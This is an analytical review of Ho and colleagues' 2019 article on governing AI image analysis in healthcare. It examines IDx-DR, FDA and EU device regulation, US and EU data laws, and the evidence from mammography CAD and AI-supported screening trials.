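# Calvin W. L. Ho and co-authors on governing AI image analysis in healthcare

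## The 2019 article and its case for professional governance

Hospitals increasingly use software to read medical images for tasks such as marking a suspicious spot on a mammogram or deciding from a retinal photograph whether a patient should see an eye specialist. Regulators examine such software before a company may sell it, and privacy law limits what anyone may do with the images. In *Governance of automated image analysis and artificial intelligence analytics in healthcare*, Ho, Soon and colleagues (2019) argue that these rules alone cannot keep medical AI worthy of patients' trust, and that doctors, especially radiologists, have to take on part of the work of governing it.

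Ho and colleagues published the article, a review, in May 2019 in *Clinical Radiology* (volume 74, issue 5). The Royal College of Radiologists, Britain's professional body for radiology, holds the copyright. They collected no data of their own and based their case on statutes, policy reports, clinical studies and a good deal of commentary, 71 references in all. Ho, the lead author, is a lawyer and bioethicist who then worked at the Centre for Biomedical Ethics of the National University of Singapore. D. Soon came from the neurology division of the National University Hospital, K. Caals from the university's geography department and J. Kapur from the hospital's department of diagnostic imaging. Kapur was the only one of the four who worked in radiology. Ho is now an associate professor at Monash Law School, according to Monash University.

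Machine learning covers methods that find patterns in data automatically and use them to predict or decide. The software learns what a tumour looks like from examples, not from a written description. In most image analysis, people have labelled those examples beforehand, which is called supervised learning. Deep learning is a kind of machine learning that doesn't need a person to pick out the relevant features of the image first. Radiologists met these methods mainly through CAD, which stands for both computer-aided detection (the software marks a possible abnormality) and computer-aided diagnosis (it also classifies what it has found).

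### IDx-DR, the opening example

Ho and colleagues open with IDx-DR, a program that goes further than CAD usually does because it works without a clinician interpreting the image. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company IDx to market it for screening adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first AI diagnostic system the agency had authorised to work without that interpretation. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that more than 24,000 Americans lose vision to the disease each year, and that fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

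The screening happens in a primary care office, where a staff member takes two colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. In the trial, four hours of training were enough for people who had never photographed an eye. A program on the office computer then sends the four images to a company server, according to the FDA's summary (reproduced on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page).

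On the server, one algorithm checks the images' focus, exposure, colour balance and field of view. If the images fail, the operator retakes them, and after three failures widens the patient's pupils with drops. Once the images pass, a diagnostic algorithm searches them for known signs of the disease, such as haemorrhages and microaneurysms (small bulges in the blood vessels). Each kind of lesion has its own detector, and another machine-learning program combines their outputs into one answer for the patient, all within seconds.

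The software gives one of two answers, and Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* reproduces their wording. Either the software has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye care professional, or it has not and the patient should be rescreened in 12 months. A patient whose eyes yield no usable image even after the drops should also see a specialist, because cataract or serious retinopathy may be the reason. The software looks for only one disease and provides no treatment. A physician still gives the patient the result and advises them.

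Ho and colleagues describe IDx-DR as capable of machine learning, which could mislead a newcomer. Its makers trained it by machine learning but locked it before the trial that supported its approval, so that the same images would always give the same answer. The product is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. Its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (March 2026).

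### What the authors mean by governance

IDx-DR reached patients because a regulator approved it, but Ho and colleagues treat approval as only one part of governance. They start from *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018), in which the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes governance, regulation and ethics as overlapping but distinct. Governance is the practice of setting and carrying out policies, procedures and standards for the digital world. Regulation is the law on the same matters. Ethics is the evaluation of what is morally good, which shapes both laws and policies. Floridi co-chaired work on a "Data Science Ethical Framework" for the British Cabinet Office, and remarks that many of its recommendations were simply sensible management and had nothing to do with ethics.

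Ho and colleagues doubt that ethics and regulation can be separated so neatly. For the purposes of their article, they treat both as "constitutive of, and indistinguishable from, governance". Floridi also allows "governance" as shorthand for the whole set, provided that everyone knows it is shorthand, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. They still differ, because Floridi keeps the distinctions that the word "indistinguishable" removes.

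The broad definition has some merit in medicine, because much of what guides clinicians' behaviour is not found in statutes. The duty of confidentiality appears in both statutes and professional guidelines. Where the law judges a doctor's care by the practice of the profession, a recommendation from a college of radiologists can matter in court even though no legislature voted on it.

The definition does not make clear which duties are binding and which are advice. It would count as failures of governance both a hospital in the European Union mishandling patient data and a radiologist never learning how unrepresentative training data can distort a program's results. The hospital can break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives the patient a right to a judicial remedy, but the radiologist breaks no rule that the authors identify.

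The definition also fits awkwardly with the article's thesis that law is insufficient, since that thesis requires distinguishing law from whatever must supplement it. Floridi draws this distinction when he says that regulation determines which moves are legal, but not which of the legal moves are best. Ho and colleagues need the same distinction, and they rely on it in their conclusion when they call for a much closer integration of ethics, laws and good practices, which assumes that these are different things.

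### The argument from trust

The case for professional leadership runs through the first half of the article rather than standing in one place. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Medical care rests on patients' trust in professionals who have a duty to act for them.
2. AI may disrupt the relationships and the flows of information that support this trust.
3. Sustaining trust, and deserving it, is in the public interest and therefore a goal of governance.
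4. Formal rules alone cannot secure it, especially where commercial interests push policy towards a "light touch".
5. So clinicians, and radiologists in particular, must lead.

The argument starts with the fiduciary relationship, in which one party must act in the best interests of another who depends on it. Licensed professionals deliver care at approved premises and have knowledge that patients lack. Ho and colleagues discuss both patients' trust and the trustworthiness of clinicians and health systems. But patients might trust a screening program that misses disease, or refuse a good one, so a governance scheme that raised trust without improving the software or its use would have failed.

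Ho and colleagues expect AI to unsettle this arrangement in several ways. Lay people may eventually get accurate diagnoses without a clinician. In many health systems doctors already work in shifts, and fewer of them follow an illness from its first signs to its outcome. Software may take over some of the work of coordinating a patient's care, while the clinician remains ethically and legally responsible. (The manufacturer of IDx-DR does accept liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional.) Machine learning also requires someone to record the patient's personal information, which may reduce privacy. These are forecasts, and most of them rest on two short articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Ho and colleagues cite no survey or experiment on whether AI changes patients' trust in their doctors. They also grant that disruption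 need not be bad so long as the goals of medicine survive it.

Ho and co-authors say AI might disrupt the "contextual integrity" of healthcare. The term comes from Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of information ethics, whom they do not cite. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed it as a standard for judging privacy. She argued that each area of social life has its own norms about which information people may gather and where it may go, and that a practice violates privacy when it breaks those norms. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a patient talking to a doctor, where sharing details of a physical condition is appropriate but sharing a salary is not.

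Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the conditions under which it passes. Comparing these features before and after a new technology arrives shows what has changed. With IDx-DR, a photograph that might once have gone from a clinic to an eye specialist goes to a company's server. The patient and the type of information are the same, but the recipient is different and the conditions may be too. These changes alone do not make the new flow wrong, but it must serve the aims of healthcare, such as curing disease and relieving pain, and people disagree about how to rank those aims.

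Ho and colleagues use "contextual integrity" more loosely than Nissenbaum does. They apply it to healthcare as a whole and describe a flow of care from the professional, through approved channels, to the patient. Their proviso about the goals of medicine comes close to Nissenbaum's test, but they leave out her five features, so readers cannot tell harmful disruptions from harmless ones. They also overlook her concern that machine learning software can infer new information from old, and that norms adequate for the original data may not be adequate for what is inferred. Someone who has a retinal photograph taken to check for one disease has not obviously accepted every other conclusion a program might draw from it.

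The least contentious part of the argument is that trust is a public interest, not just a concern of the profession. For example, the law has long protected confidentiality because patients confide in doctors who will keep what they hear private, and everyone benefits from a health system in which patients speak openly.

It is harder to show that formal rules are insufficient, and Ho and his co-authors do not separate their two arguments for this claim. The first is Floridi's argument that law leaves open which of the permitted courses of action is best. The second is the political argument that large commercial interests drive AI and that governments anxious about growth may regulate it lightly. As evidence, they cite American policy documents and a 2016 report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, which they read as calling for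 a "light touch".

That is a compressed account of the British report. The committee heard from the trade body techUK that over-regulation at this stage could stifle innovation, and it concluded that sector-wide rules would be premature. According to Digital Watch's *UK parliamentary committee calls for proactive measures*, it also wanted serious and continuing attention to bias, transparency and ways of verifying that AI systems work as intended. One of its witnesses, the roboticist Alan Winfield, suggested that people trust airlines partly because they know that the industry is highly regulated and that investigators look into every accident properly. On that view strict rules are a source of trust, which counts against Ho and colleagues' case. If commercial pressure has made the rules weak, the obvious remedy is to strengthen them. Ho and colleagues mention a European Parliament committee's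 proposal for a regulatory agency but never weigh it against leadership by the profession. This objection doesn't defeat Floridi's point, but it does defeat the political argument, at least as a reason for turning to doctors.

### Why radiologists should lead

Ho and colleagues turn to doctors mostly because of their position, since radiologists will be "critical gatekeepers" between imaging software and patients. Radiologists' professional bodies also have expertise, social standing and public responsibilities. Ho and colleagues derive five duties from this, ranging from questioning a tool's clinical value to brokering terms for the use of patients' data. IDx-DR is an odd introduction to that conclusion because it involves no radiologists. Primary care staff take the pictures, and the software replaces a reading by eye doctors.

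A more serious difficulty is that radiologists have jobs and income at stake. If they decide which tools enter their workplace, they might, even in good faith, set the bar too high for software that could replace them and too low for software that lets them bill for more scans. The authors recommend a "radiologist-in-the-loop", which would also let radiologists keep their jobs. This may well be the best arrangement for patients, but someone outside the profession should check whether it is.

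Ho and colleagues reply that anxiety over job losses "could be a red herring" that distracts from the need for measured and consultative leadership. They argue that clinicians' central concern should remain securing trust and value for patients, with or without AI.

This is sound advice to radiologists, but it does not adequately answer the objection, which concerns what may sway them regardless of what they ought to care about. Ho and his co-authors also call it an open question whether AI will replace radiologists in daily practice, and they expect that someone may have to manage job displacement as routine tasks become automated.

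Ho and colleagues could have made a better reply from their own materials, namely that doctors have always had a financial interest in the treatments they recommend, and that fiduciary duty exists partly to keep that interest in check. This reply is less helpful for a professional college than for a doctor treating a patient, because a college speaks for its members as well as to the public and owes no fiduciary duty to any particular patient. Ho and colleagues do want regulators, policymakers and lay people in the discussion, which would dilute the profession's influence, but they give professional bodies the task of starting and moderating it. When they discuss commercial influence, they list questions from the literature about who sets the agenda for AI governance and who ultimately benefits. They do not ask those questions of radiologists, and they propose no safeguard such as disclosure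 of interests, lay votes or outside review.

Radiologists were willing to take the role. HealthManagement (2019) reported that seven societies, including the European Society of Radiology, the American College of Radiology and the Canadian Association of Radiologists, had issued a joint statement on the ethics of AI in radiology. The other four came from radiology, imaging informatics and medical physics, and none of the seven was a patients' organisation.

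## The device rules and data laws the article describes

How much of the governance of AI image analysis is left to radiologists depends on how much the law already covers. Ho and colleagues review device regulation and data protection in the United States and Europe and find both incomplete. They are right about several of the gaps but misdescribe some of the rules, and these mistakes affect the strength of their case for professional leadership.

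### Routes to market

Software as a medical device (SaMD) performs a medical function without being part of a physical device. IDx-DR qualifies because the camera that takes the photographs is a separate product made by another manufacturer.

The FDA regulates such software according to risk. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, which must meet "special controls", or requirements specific to that type of device. High-risk devices are in Class III and undergo a much more intensive review. Hillis, Visser and colleagues report in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* (2024) that the FDA has treated most AI for radiology as Class II.

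A company with a Class II product usually files a 510(k), an application to show that the product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate" already on sale. In 2018 IDx had no predicate. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* page, De Novo review is for novel devices that have no legally marketed predicate but that regulatory controls can make reasonably safe and effective. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it allows the product to be sold and creates a new device type that later products can join.

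Breakthrough designation is separate from De Novo review and gives a company more guidance from the FDA and a faster review. Ho and colleagues describe it as for devices that better treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating disease for which no approved alternative exists. Hillis and colleagues point out that the device must still pass the ordinary review. IDx filed its De Novo request on 12 January 2018 and received an answer on 11 April. Ho and colleagues say IDx-DR received both the De Novo review and the designation because it was novel and of low to moderate risk. That explains only the De Novo review, since by their own description the designation depends on how serious the disease is and whether an approved alternative exists.

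European law also regulates medical devices by risk. A medical device is any instrument, including software, that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Ho and colleagues write that the manufacturer or an independent certification body assesses the risks, but most diagnostic software now involves both. The manufacturer assesses the risks, and one of about 40 certification bodies, known as notified bodies, checks the work before the product gets the CE mark that allows its sale across the EU. Ho and colleagues expected new regulations to bring stricter demands for clinical data and closer monitoring of the notified bodies, mostly from 2020. The main one, the Medical Device Regulation, began to apply in May 2021 after a delay during the pandemic.

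Europe has no predicate route, which affects what a product can be sold to detect. Hillis and colleagues compare three chest X-ray programs sold in both Europe and the United States. The European versions detect 124, 10 and 15 kinds of finding, while the FDA had cleared the same algorithms for 5, 2 and 1. A radiologist therefore can't tell from a product's name what a regulator has checked it for.

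### The risk process, with IDx-DR as the example

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of a medical device throughout its life. Ho and colleagues describe its steps in general terms. Innolitics's copy of the FDA's summary of its IDx-DR decision has enough detail to illustrate each step.

The maker starts by listing hazards, which are potential sources of harm. IDx-DR could miss disease or report disease that isn't there, and the operator could submit photographs too poor to read. The maker then estimates each risk from the probability and severity of harm. A missed case may delay treatment and cause some loss of sight, while a false alarm leads to an eye examination that the patient should have had that year anyway.

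Harm is less likely than an error because diabetic retinopathy usually progresses slowly. A patient whom the software misses this year may still get treatment in time after the next screening.

Next the maker decides which risks are acceptable, often with a matrix that sets probability against severity. The maker also chooses the criteria, which regulators can question, but the standard sets no limit on missed cases.

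If a risk is too high, the maker adds a control through design or labelling and checks that it works. The FDA's controls for missed disease include clinical testing, a protocol for later software changes, and warnings on the label. Its controls for poor photographs include training and tests with novice operators. IDx aimed for usable images from at least 80% of patients and got them from 96%. In a smaller study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and 23 of the 24 got the same result every time.

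Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are applied. The maker evaluates it for each hazard and then for the device as a whole, and updates the risk file as complaints and faults are reported. The FDA concluded that the probable benefits of IDx-DR outweighed its probable risks.

One part of the FDA's reasoning is weak. The agency expected some patients the software missed to get a correct diagnosis at their annual eye examination. But many patients skip that examination, which is the main reason for screening them in primary care. A reassuring result could make some of them even less likely to go. Ho and his co-authors have a good case for placing duties on clinicians here, because whether a clinic calls its patients back after 12 months can't be established from a premarket file.

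### What the trial's figures mean for 1,000 patients

To test IDx-DR, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could fully analyse 819. An independent reading centre judged who had more than mild retinopathy, using better photographs and a scan of the retina. Against that standard, IDx-DR correctly identified 87.2% of the people who had it (the test's sensitivity) and 90.7% of those who did not (its specificity).

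The number of errors also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. The trial paper gives 23.8%, although its counts (198 of 819) come to 24.2%. Using the printed figure, 238 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The software misses 12.8% of them, about 30 people, and refers 9.3% of the 762 without the disease, about 71 people.

The trial's prevalence was higher than an ordinary clinic would see because the investigators deliberately recruited 319 patients with high blood sugar to get enough cases. Among the other 500 patients, 97 had the disease, or 19.4%. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to the trial's overall prevalence, the 19.4% figure, and a hypothetical clinic with a prevalence of 10%.

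| Prevalence | Patients with disease per 1,000 | Missed | Needless referrals | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.8% (whole trial) | 238 | 30 | 71 | 75% |
| 19.4% (without targeted recruits) | 194 | 25 | 75 | 69% |
| 10% (hypothetical) | 100 | 13 | 84 | 51% |

The raw counts are slightly worse than the published rates. The software missed 25 of 198 patients with the disease and wrongly flagged 65 of 621 without it. For every 1,000 patients who got a result, that is about 31 missed and 79 wrongly flagged. The published specificity is higher because the investigators adjusted it for the targeted recruitment. About 4% of patients got no result because their images were too poor, and they also need a referral.

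Abràmoff and colleagues report that the software beat its target of 85% sensitivity. Their estimate was above 85%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little under 85%. The formal test was only whether sensitivity exceeded 75%. IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company, although an outside firm held the software and the results until the data were final.

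These error rates look better when compared with ophthalmologists' direct eye examinations. In earlier studies that the trial paper cites, those examinations caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. Patients who never see an ophthalmologist go undiagnosed.

Ho and colleagues describe the trial as a relatively small study of carefully selected patients under highly controlled conditions. This is partly fair, because the investigators excluded people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, and everyone used the same camera. But the clinics' own novice staff ran the software, as they would in ordinary use. Ho and colleagues also write that IDx-DR can't evaluate the most severe retinopathy. In the trial, it flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form, but it can't identify them as more urgent than the other patients it flags.

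### Locked, adaptive and unsupervised

The authors' main doubt about the trial is whether it tested the algorithm's ability to learn. IDx had locked the algorithm beforehand, so the authors call it "questionable whether the AI feature itself was tested", a point they take from a 2018 commentary by Pearse Keane and Eric Topol.

The trial tested what the software had already learned, but it did not test further learning and could not sensibly have done so. If the program had kept changing during the trial, a series of slightly different versions would have assessed the 900 participants, and the final figures would not have described any one version. Clinics got the locked version, so the trial tested the product they used. Doubt about the trial on this point would be justified only if IDx had sold a version that kept learning.

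The FDA's wording may have added to the confusion. The federal regulation that resulted from the IDx-DR decision defines this type of device as one that "incorporates an adaptive algorithm", and the eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices* page still included that definition in August 2026. Yet the FDA made IDx write a protocol specifying how large a software change would require a new application.

Ho and colleagues go on to warn that "unsupervised" machine learning devices will test the limits of this kind of regulation. Their worry is about devices that "change rapidly", so the right term is "adaptive". Unsupervised learning means training on examples that nobody has labelled, which doesn't determine whether the software changes after a hospital installs it. A developer can train a program without labels and then lock it, or train one with labels and let it keep learning from each new patient. A regulator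 who followed the paper's wording would look hard at the training method and might never ask what happens after release.

Adaptive programs raise a serious concern because a premarket trial tests only one version, and the program may soon change. Hillis and colleagues distinguish software that updates itself continuously from software that people update in separate steps, and they consider the self-updating kind riskier.

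Locking an algorithm has its own problem, because the conditions in which it is used can still change. Hillis and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys stronger MRI machines, where a program trained on the old images may do worse. Monitoring after sale mostly covers malfunctions and serious injuries, so it would not necessarily catch this. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for eye-screening software lists one adverse event report for 2025, which concerned glaucoma and raised eye pressure. There may have been little else to report, but missed cases of retinopathy could also go unreported, because they don't look like malfunctions and the clinic may never learn of them.

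### Scherer's four difficulties

Ho and colleagues class device review as ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before harm occurs. They borrow the term from Matthew Scherer, whose 2016 article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* gives four reasons why such rules are hard to apply to AI:

- Discreetness: developers need little visible infrastructure, so a regulator may not know that the work is going on.
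- Discreteness: a system may combine separate components whose makers never coordinated with one another.
- Diffuseness: the people who build it may be scattered across many places and jurisdictions.
- Opacity: outsiders may be unable to find out how it works.

Scherer was writing about AI in general, and medical devices are an easier case. Discreetness matters much less when a company must approach the regulator before selling its product. The FDA limited the problem of discreteness by authorising IDx-DR for use with only one camera model. Opacity is harder to deal with. IDx keeps its source code private, although the program's separate detectors for each kind of lesion should make its answers easier to check than those of a single large network. Ho and his co-authors list the four difficulties but don't consider which of them device law already addresses.

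### Whether later devices face a higher threshold

Ho and colleagues write in their conclusion that similar software now faces "a higher regulatory threshold" under De Novo review because a device for diabetic retinopathy is already on the market. This is close to the opposite of how the system works. De Novo review is for devices without a predicate, and IDx-DR, the diabetic retinopathy device, became the predicate for later devices of its type. The FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) describes the 510(k) route open to those later devices as "less burdensome". *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, in the trade publication BioCentury, had also explained that the IDx-DR decision opened this route.

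The FDA later reviewed Eyenuk's EyeArt (FDA, 2020), an update to IDx-DR (FDA, 2021) and AEYE-DS (FDA, 2022) through the 510(k) pathway. It also cleared a new version of EyeArt, on an application it received in May 2023.

A company that takes the easier route still needs clinical evidence, because the special controls that the FDA wrote for IDx-DR apply to every later device of the type. The eCFR text requires clinical data on sensitivity and specificity under realistic conditions, a training programme for operators and a test of whether the training works. The FDA (2026) cleared iPredict-DR in July of that year as equivalent to IDx-DR, after a trial with 871 patients in the main analysis. The device had a sensitivity of 85.6% and a specificity of 91.8%, catching a slightly smaller share of cases than IDx-DR and raising slightly fewer false alarms. The standard for clearance appears to be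 about as high as it was in 2018.

The authors have a point if they mean that a later company may find it harder to get Breakthrough designation now that an approved alternative exists. But they name De Novo review, and losing the extra guidance that comes with Breakthrough designation is different from facing a higher threshold.

Critics of the 510(k) route have the opposite worry. Hillis and colleagues note that 510(k) devices are the most recalled medical devices, and that a company may use a recalled product as its predicate. They also report criticism that some AI devices perform different tasks from the predicates used to clear them. This would have supported Ho and his co-authors' thesis better than the claim they made.

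### The data laws

Ho and colleagues present American privacy law as a patchwork and cover three federal statutes. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies may disclose about people and gives those people rights over their records, but it doesn't apply to private hospitals. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) stops health insurers and employers from using certain genetic information against people. Ho and colleagues object that it leaves access to genetic data, and other uses of it, largely unrestricted. GINA also has little relevance to most image analysis, because a mammogram or a retinal photograph isn't genetic information.

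The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) matters much more, and the authors' description of it is misleading. They write that it protects current and potential employees from discrimination by health insurers and employers. Its discrimination provisions are narrower. They stop group health plans, including those employers sponsor, from denying someone cover or charging them more because of their health. They don't stop an employer from refusing to hire a sick applicant, which is a matter for disability law.

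The most relevant rule for imaging software is the Privacy Rule, which the US health department wrote under HIPAA. It allows a clinic to share a patient's information for treatment, payment and the running of its services without the patient's authorisation. A clinic using IDx-DR can therefore send photographs to the company's server under a contract that requires the company to protect them. Ho and his co-authors repeat a criticism that HIPAA regulates disclosure more than it protects privacy, with no audit trail for most disclosures. The criticism has some merit, because the list of disclosures that patients have a right to see leaves out those made for treatment, payment and the running of services. Ho and his co-authors also say that HIPAA doesn't specify which cybersecurity measures an institution must take. HIPAA's Security Rule does name kinds of safeguard, such as access controls,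 but lets the institution choose the technology.

In Europe, the GDPR covers most of these issues. It gives people rights to know how others are processing their data, to correct it and to go to court over a breach. Ho and colleagues stress that it requires explicit consent to use health information, but acknowledge exceptions for purposes such as research. Those exceptions are wide, since consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing data, and a hospital can normally process a scan to treat the patient without relying on consent. The authors find it unclear how the law applies to medical research, especially when the body overseeing a study is outside the EU.

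The most important gap concerns anonymised data, which falls outside data protection law once nobody can reasonably identify the person. Developers have good reason to use such data because they need large, varied sets of images. Once the data is anonymised, patients have no right to object to its use or even to be told about it. The authors add that developers may derive sensitive information from sources that no clear rule covers. Laws that protect only identifiable people can't easily deal with this, so the authors propose a wider social contract on the use of health data.

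All four authors worked in Singapore, but they discuss American, British and EU policy and no Singapore law. Singapore has its own Personal Data Protection Act and device regulator, the Health Sciences Authority. A British journal may have wanted examples closer to home, but the omission means the authors' general claim about the limits of law rests on a few Western systems.

### The rules in 2026

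American law now partly addresses the problem of changing software. Under a predetermined change control plan, a company tells the FDA in advance which changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. In June 2026 the FDA published an order formally recording a February 2023 decision to place a type of radiology software "with predetermined change control plan" in Class II.

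A plan of this kind covers specified changes, so it would not allow software to learn without limit. Hillis and colleagues, writing about an earlier draft of the guidance, pointed out that companies may struggle to predict what changes they will need and may write vague plans to compensate.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no such plans, but the EU AI Act of 2024 allows changes that a provider has specified in advance. The Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device, which includes most diagnostic software. Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk duties for these products would begin in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, so the current text of the Act may have a later date.

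The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, is directly relevant to the authors' concern about access to data. It sets up public bodies that can permit researchers and companies to use health data for listed purposes, including the training and testing of medical AI. Patients can opt out of this reuse. Most of the rules on it apply from March 2029, and those for some types of data, such as genomic data, apply from 2031.

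## What the article asks of radiologists

Ho and colleagues give radiologists five duties to fill gaps in device and data law. Some fall on individual radiologists and others on their professional bodies, and the article doesn't always make clear which. The evidence for these duties is uneven.

### Clinical and social value

Radiologists' first duty is to ask whether a tool benefits patients and the health system enough to justify its cost. Ho and colleagues want professional bodies to start and moderate a discussion of this question, and to include lay people in it. Their main example is CAD for mammograms (breast X-rays).

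American radiologists adopted CAD before anyone had good evidence that it helped. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay more for it. Radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, but by 2008 they used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD in ordinary practice between 2003 and 2009 with 129,807 read without it. They used tumour registries to find out which women had breast cancer within a year.

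CAD made almost no difference overall. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and their specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, respectively. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about that subgroup, and the study didn't randomly assign mammograms to CAD. Still, it strongly supports the view that a regulator's approval doesn't establish a tool's value.

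Ho and colleagues also write that CAD significantly improves breast cancer detection compared with one radiologist working alone. They cite two studies (references 47 and 48), but neither concerns breast cancer. The first measured how well radiologists using CAD found lung nodules on CT scans. In the second, researchers ran four CAD systems on earlier scans of 50 lung cancers that screening had missed, and the systems found 56% to 70% of them, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD finds most lung cancers undetected on CT*. A sample of only missed cancers can't show how CAD affects detection or false alarms in a screening programme.

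A 2008 meta-analysis of ten breast imaging studies found that CAD led radiologists to recall more women for further tests without significantly improving detection. Lehman and colleagues cite this meta-analysis, and Ho and colleagues cite Lehman and colleagues just before making the opposite claim.

Britain and several other European countries have two people read each mammogram, and Ho and colleagues find it less clear that CAD can match a second reader. Their plausible explanation is that a CAD mark has no authority of its own, so a radiologist who passed over a shadow because of some bias may dismiss the mark because of the same bias. A human colleague who disagrees is harder to ignore, and in many units a third reader then decides.

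CADET II, an English trial of 31,057 women, gives this explanation little support. One reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers found 7.06. If the single readers had dismissed many correct marks, they would probably have found noticeably fewer cancers. They did recall more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4% for two readers.

In *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011) used those results to estimate costs. Replacing the second reader with CAD saved £1,176 in staff time per 1,000 women. But the extra recalls cost £764, and equipment, maintenance and training cost more than the rest of the saving, so CAD cost £227 more in a large screening unit and £590 more in a small one. But if the recall rates had differed by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5, CAD would have saved money in all but the small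 units. Cheaper staff did nearly half of British readings, and CAD would also have saved money if radiologists had done them all. Ho and colleagues mention only the recall rate.

All of this evidence concerns older technology. Ho and colleagues call it "AI-based CAD", but Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that traditional CAD looked for features people had defined by hand, such as shape, size and texture. Deep learning doesn't need those definitions, so the old systems' poor results are weak evidence of how well the new ones work.

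Two large studies have since tested newer AI tools against double reading. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which software helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped detect cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer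 screening*.

The German PRAIM study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) estimate that double reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and that recalls were no more common with AI. This is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the software. Many used it for the mammograms it had tagged as normal and switched to another program for the rest, so the researchers corrected for this statistically. Some of the study's authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

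PRAIM bears directly on the argument about dismissed marks, because it shows that radiologists do dismiss the software's advice but also change their minds often enough to matter. The software showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram to be normal that the software had flagged as suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of those women had cancer.

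These results remove much of the doubt about whether AI can match a second reader, at least for these two ways of using it. They don't show whether fewer women die of breast cancer. In PRAIM, radiologists using AI also found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts (1.4 cases per 1,000 women, against 0.8 without AI). Some of these cases would never have become dangerous, so finding them may lead to needless treatment. Researchers can estimate how often that happens, but patients should have a say in how much overtreatment is acceptable for each dangerous cancer that radiologists catch early. The discussion that Ho and colleagues propose would be most useful on this question.

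England is now running a larger trial. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million programme will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun.

### Technical knowledge

The second duty is to close gaps in radiologists' technical knowledge. The article bases most of this duty on the views of a Canadian Association of Radiologists working group, which wants radiologists to know the main AI techniques and terms and to understand why labelled training data is hard to prepare. Ho and colleagues add that the profession needs guidance on explaining AI to patients.

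A radiologist could learn all of this and still not know whether to trust a particular product. Knowing how to read test results is probably more useful. Brady and colleagues describe two common faults in developers' evidence: giving a single accuracy figure without a range, and leaving out the conditions in which the software fails. A hospital could teach its radiologists to look for both before it buys a product.

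Ho and colleagues cite no study in which training made radiologists better at using AI. Experience alone did not seem to help with the older CAD, since the results stayed the same when Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year of using it. The PRAIM radiologists all had training before using the software, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

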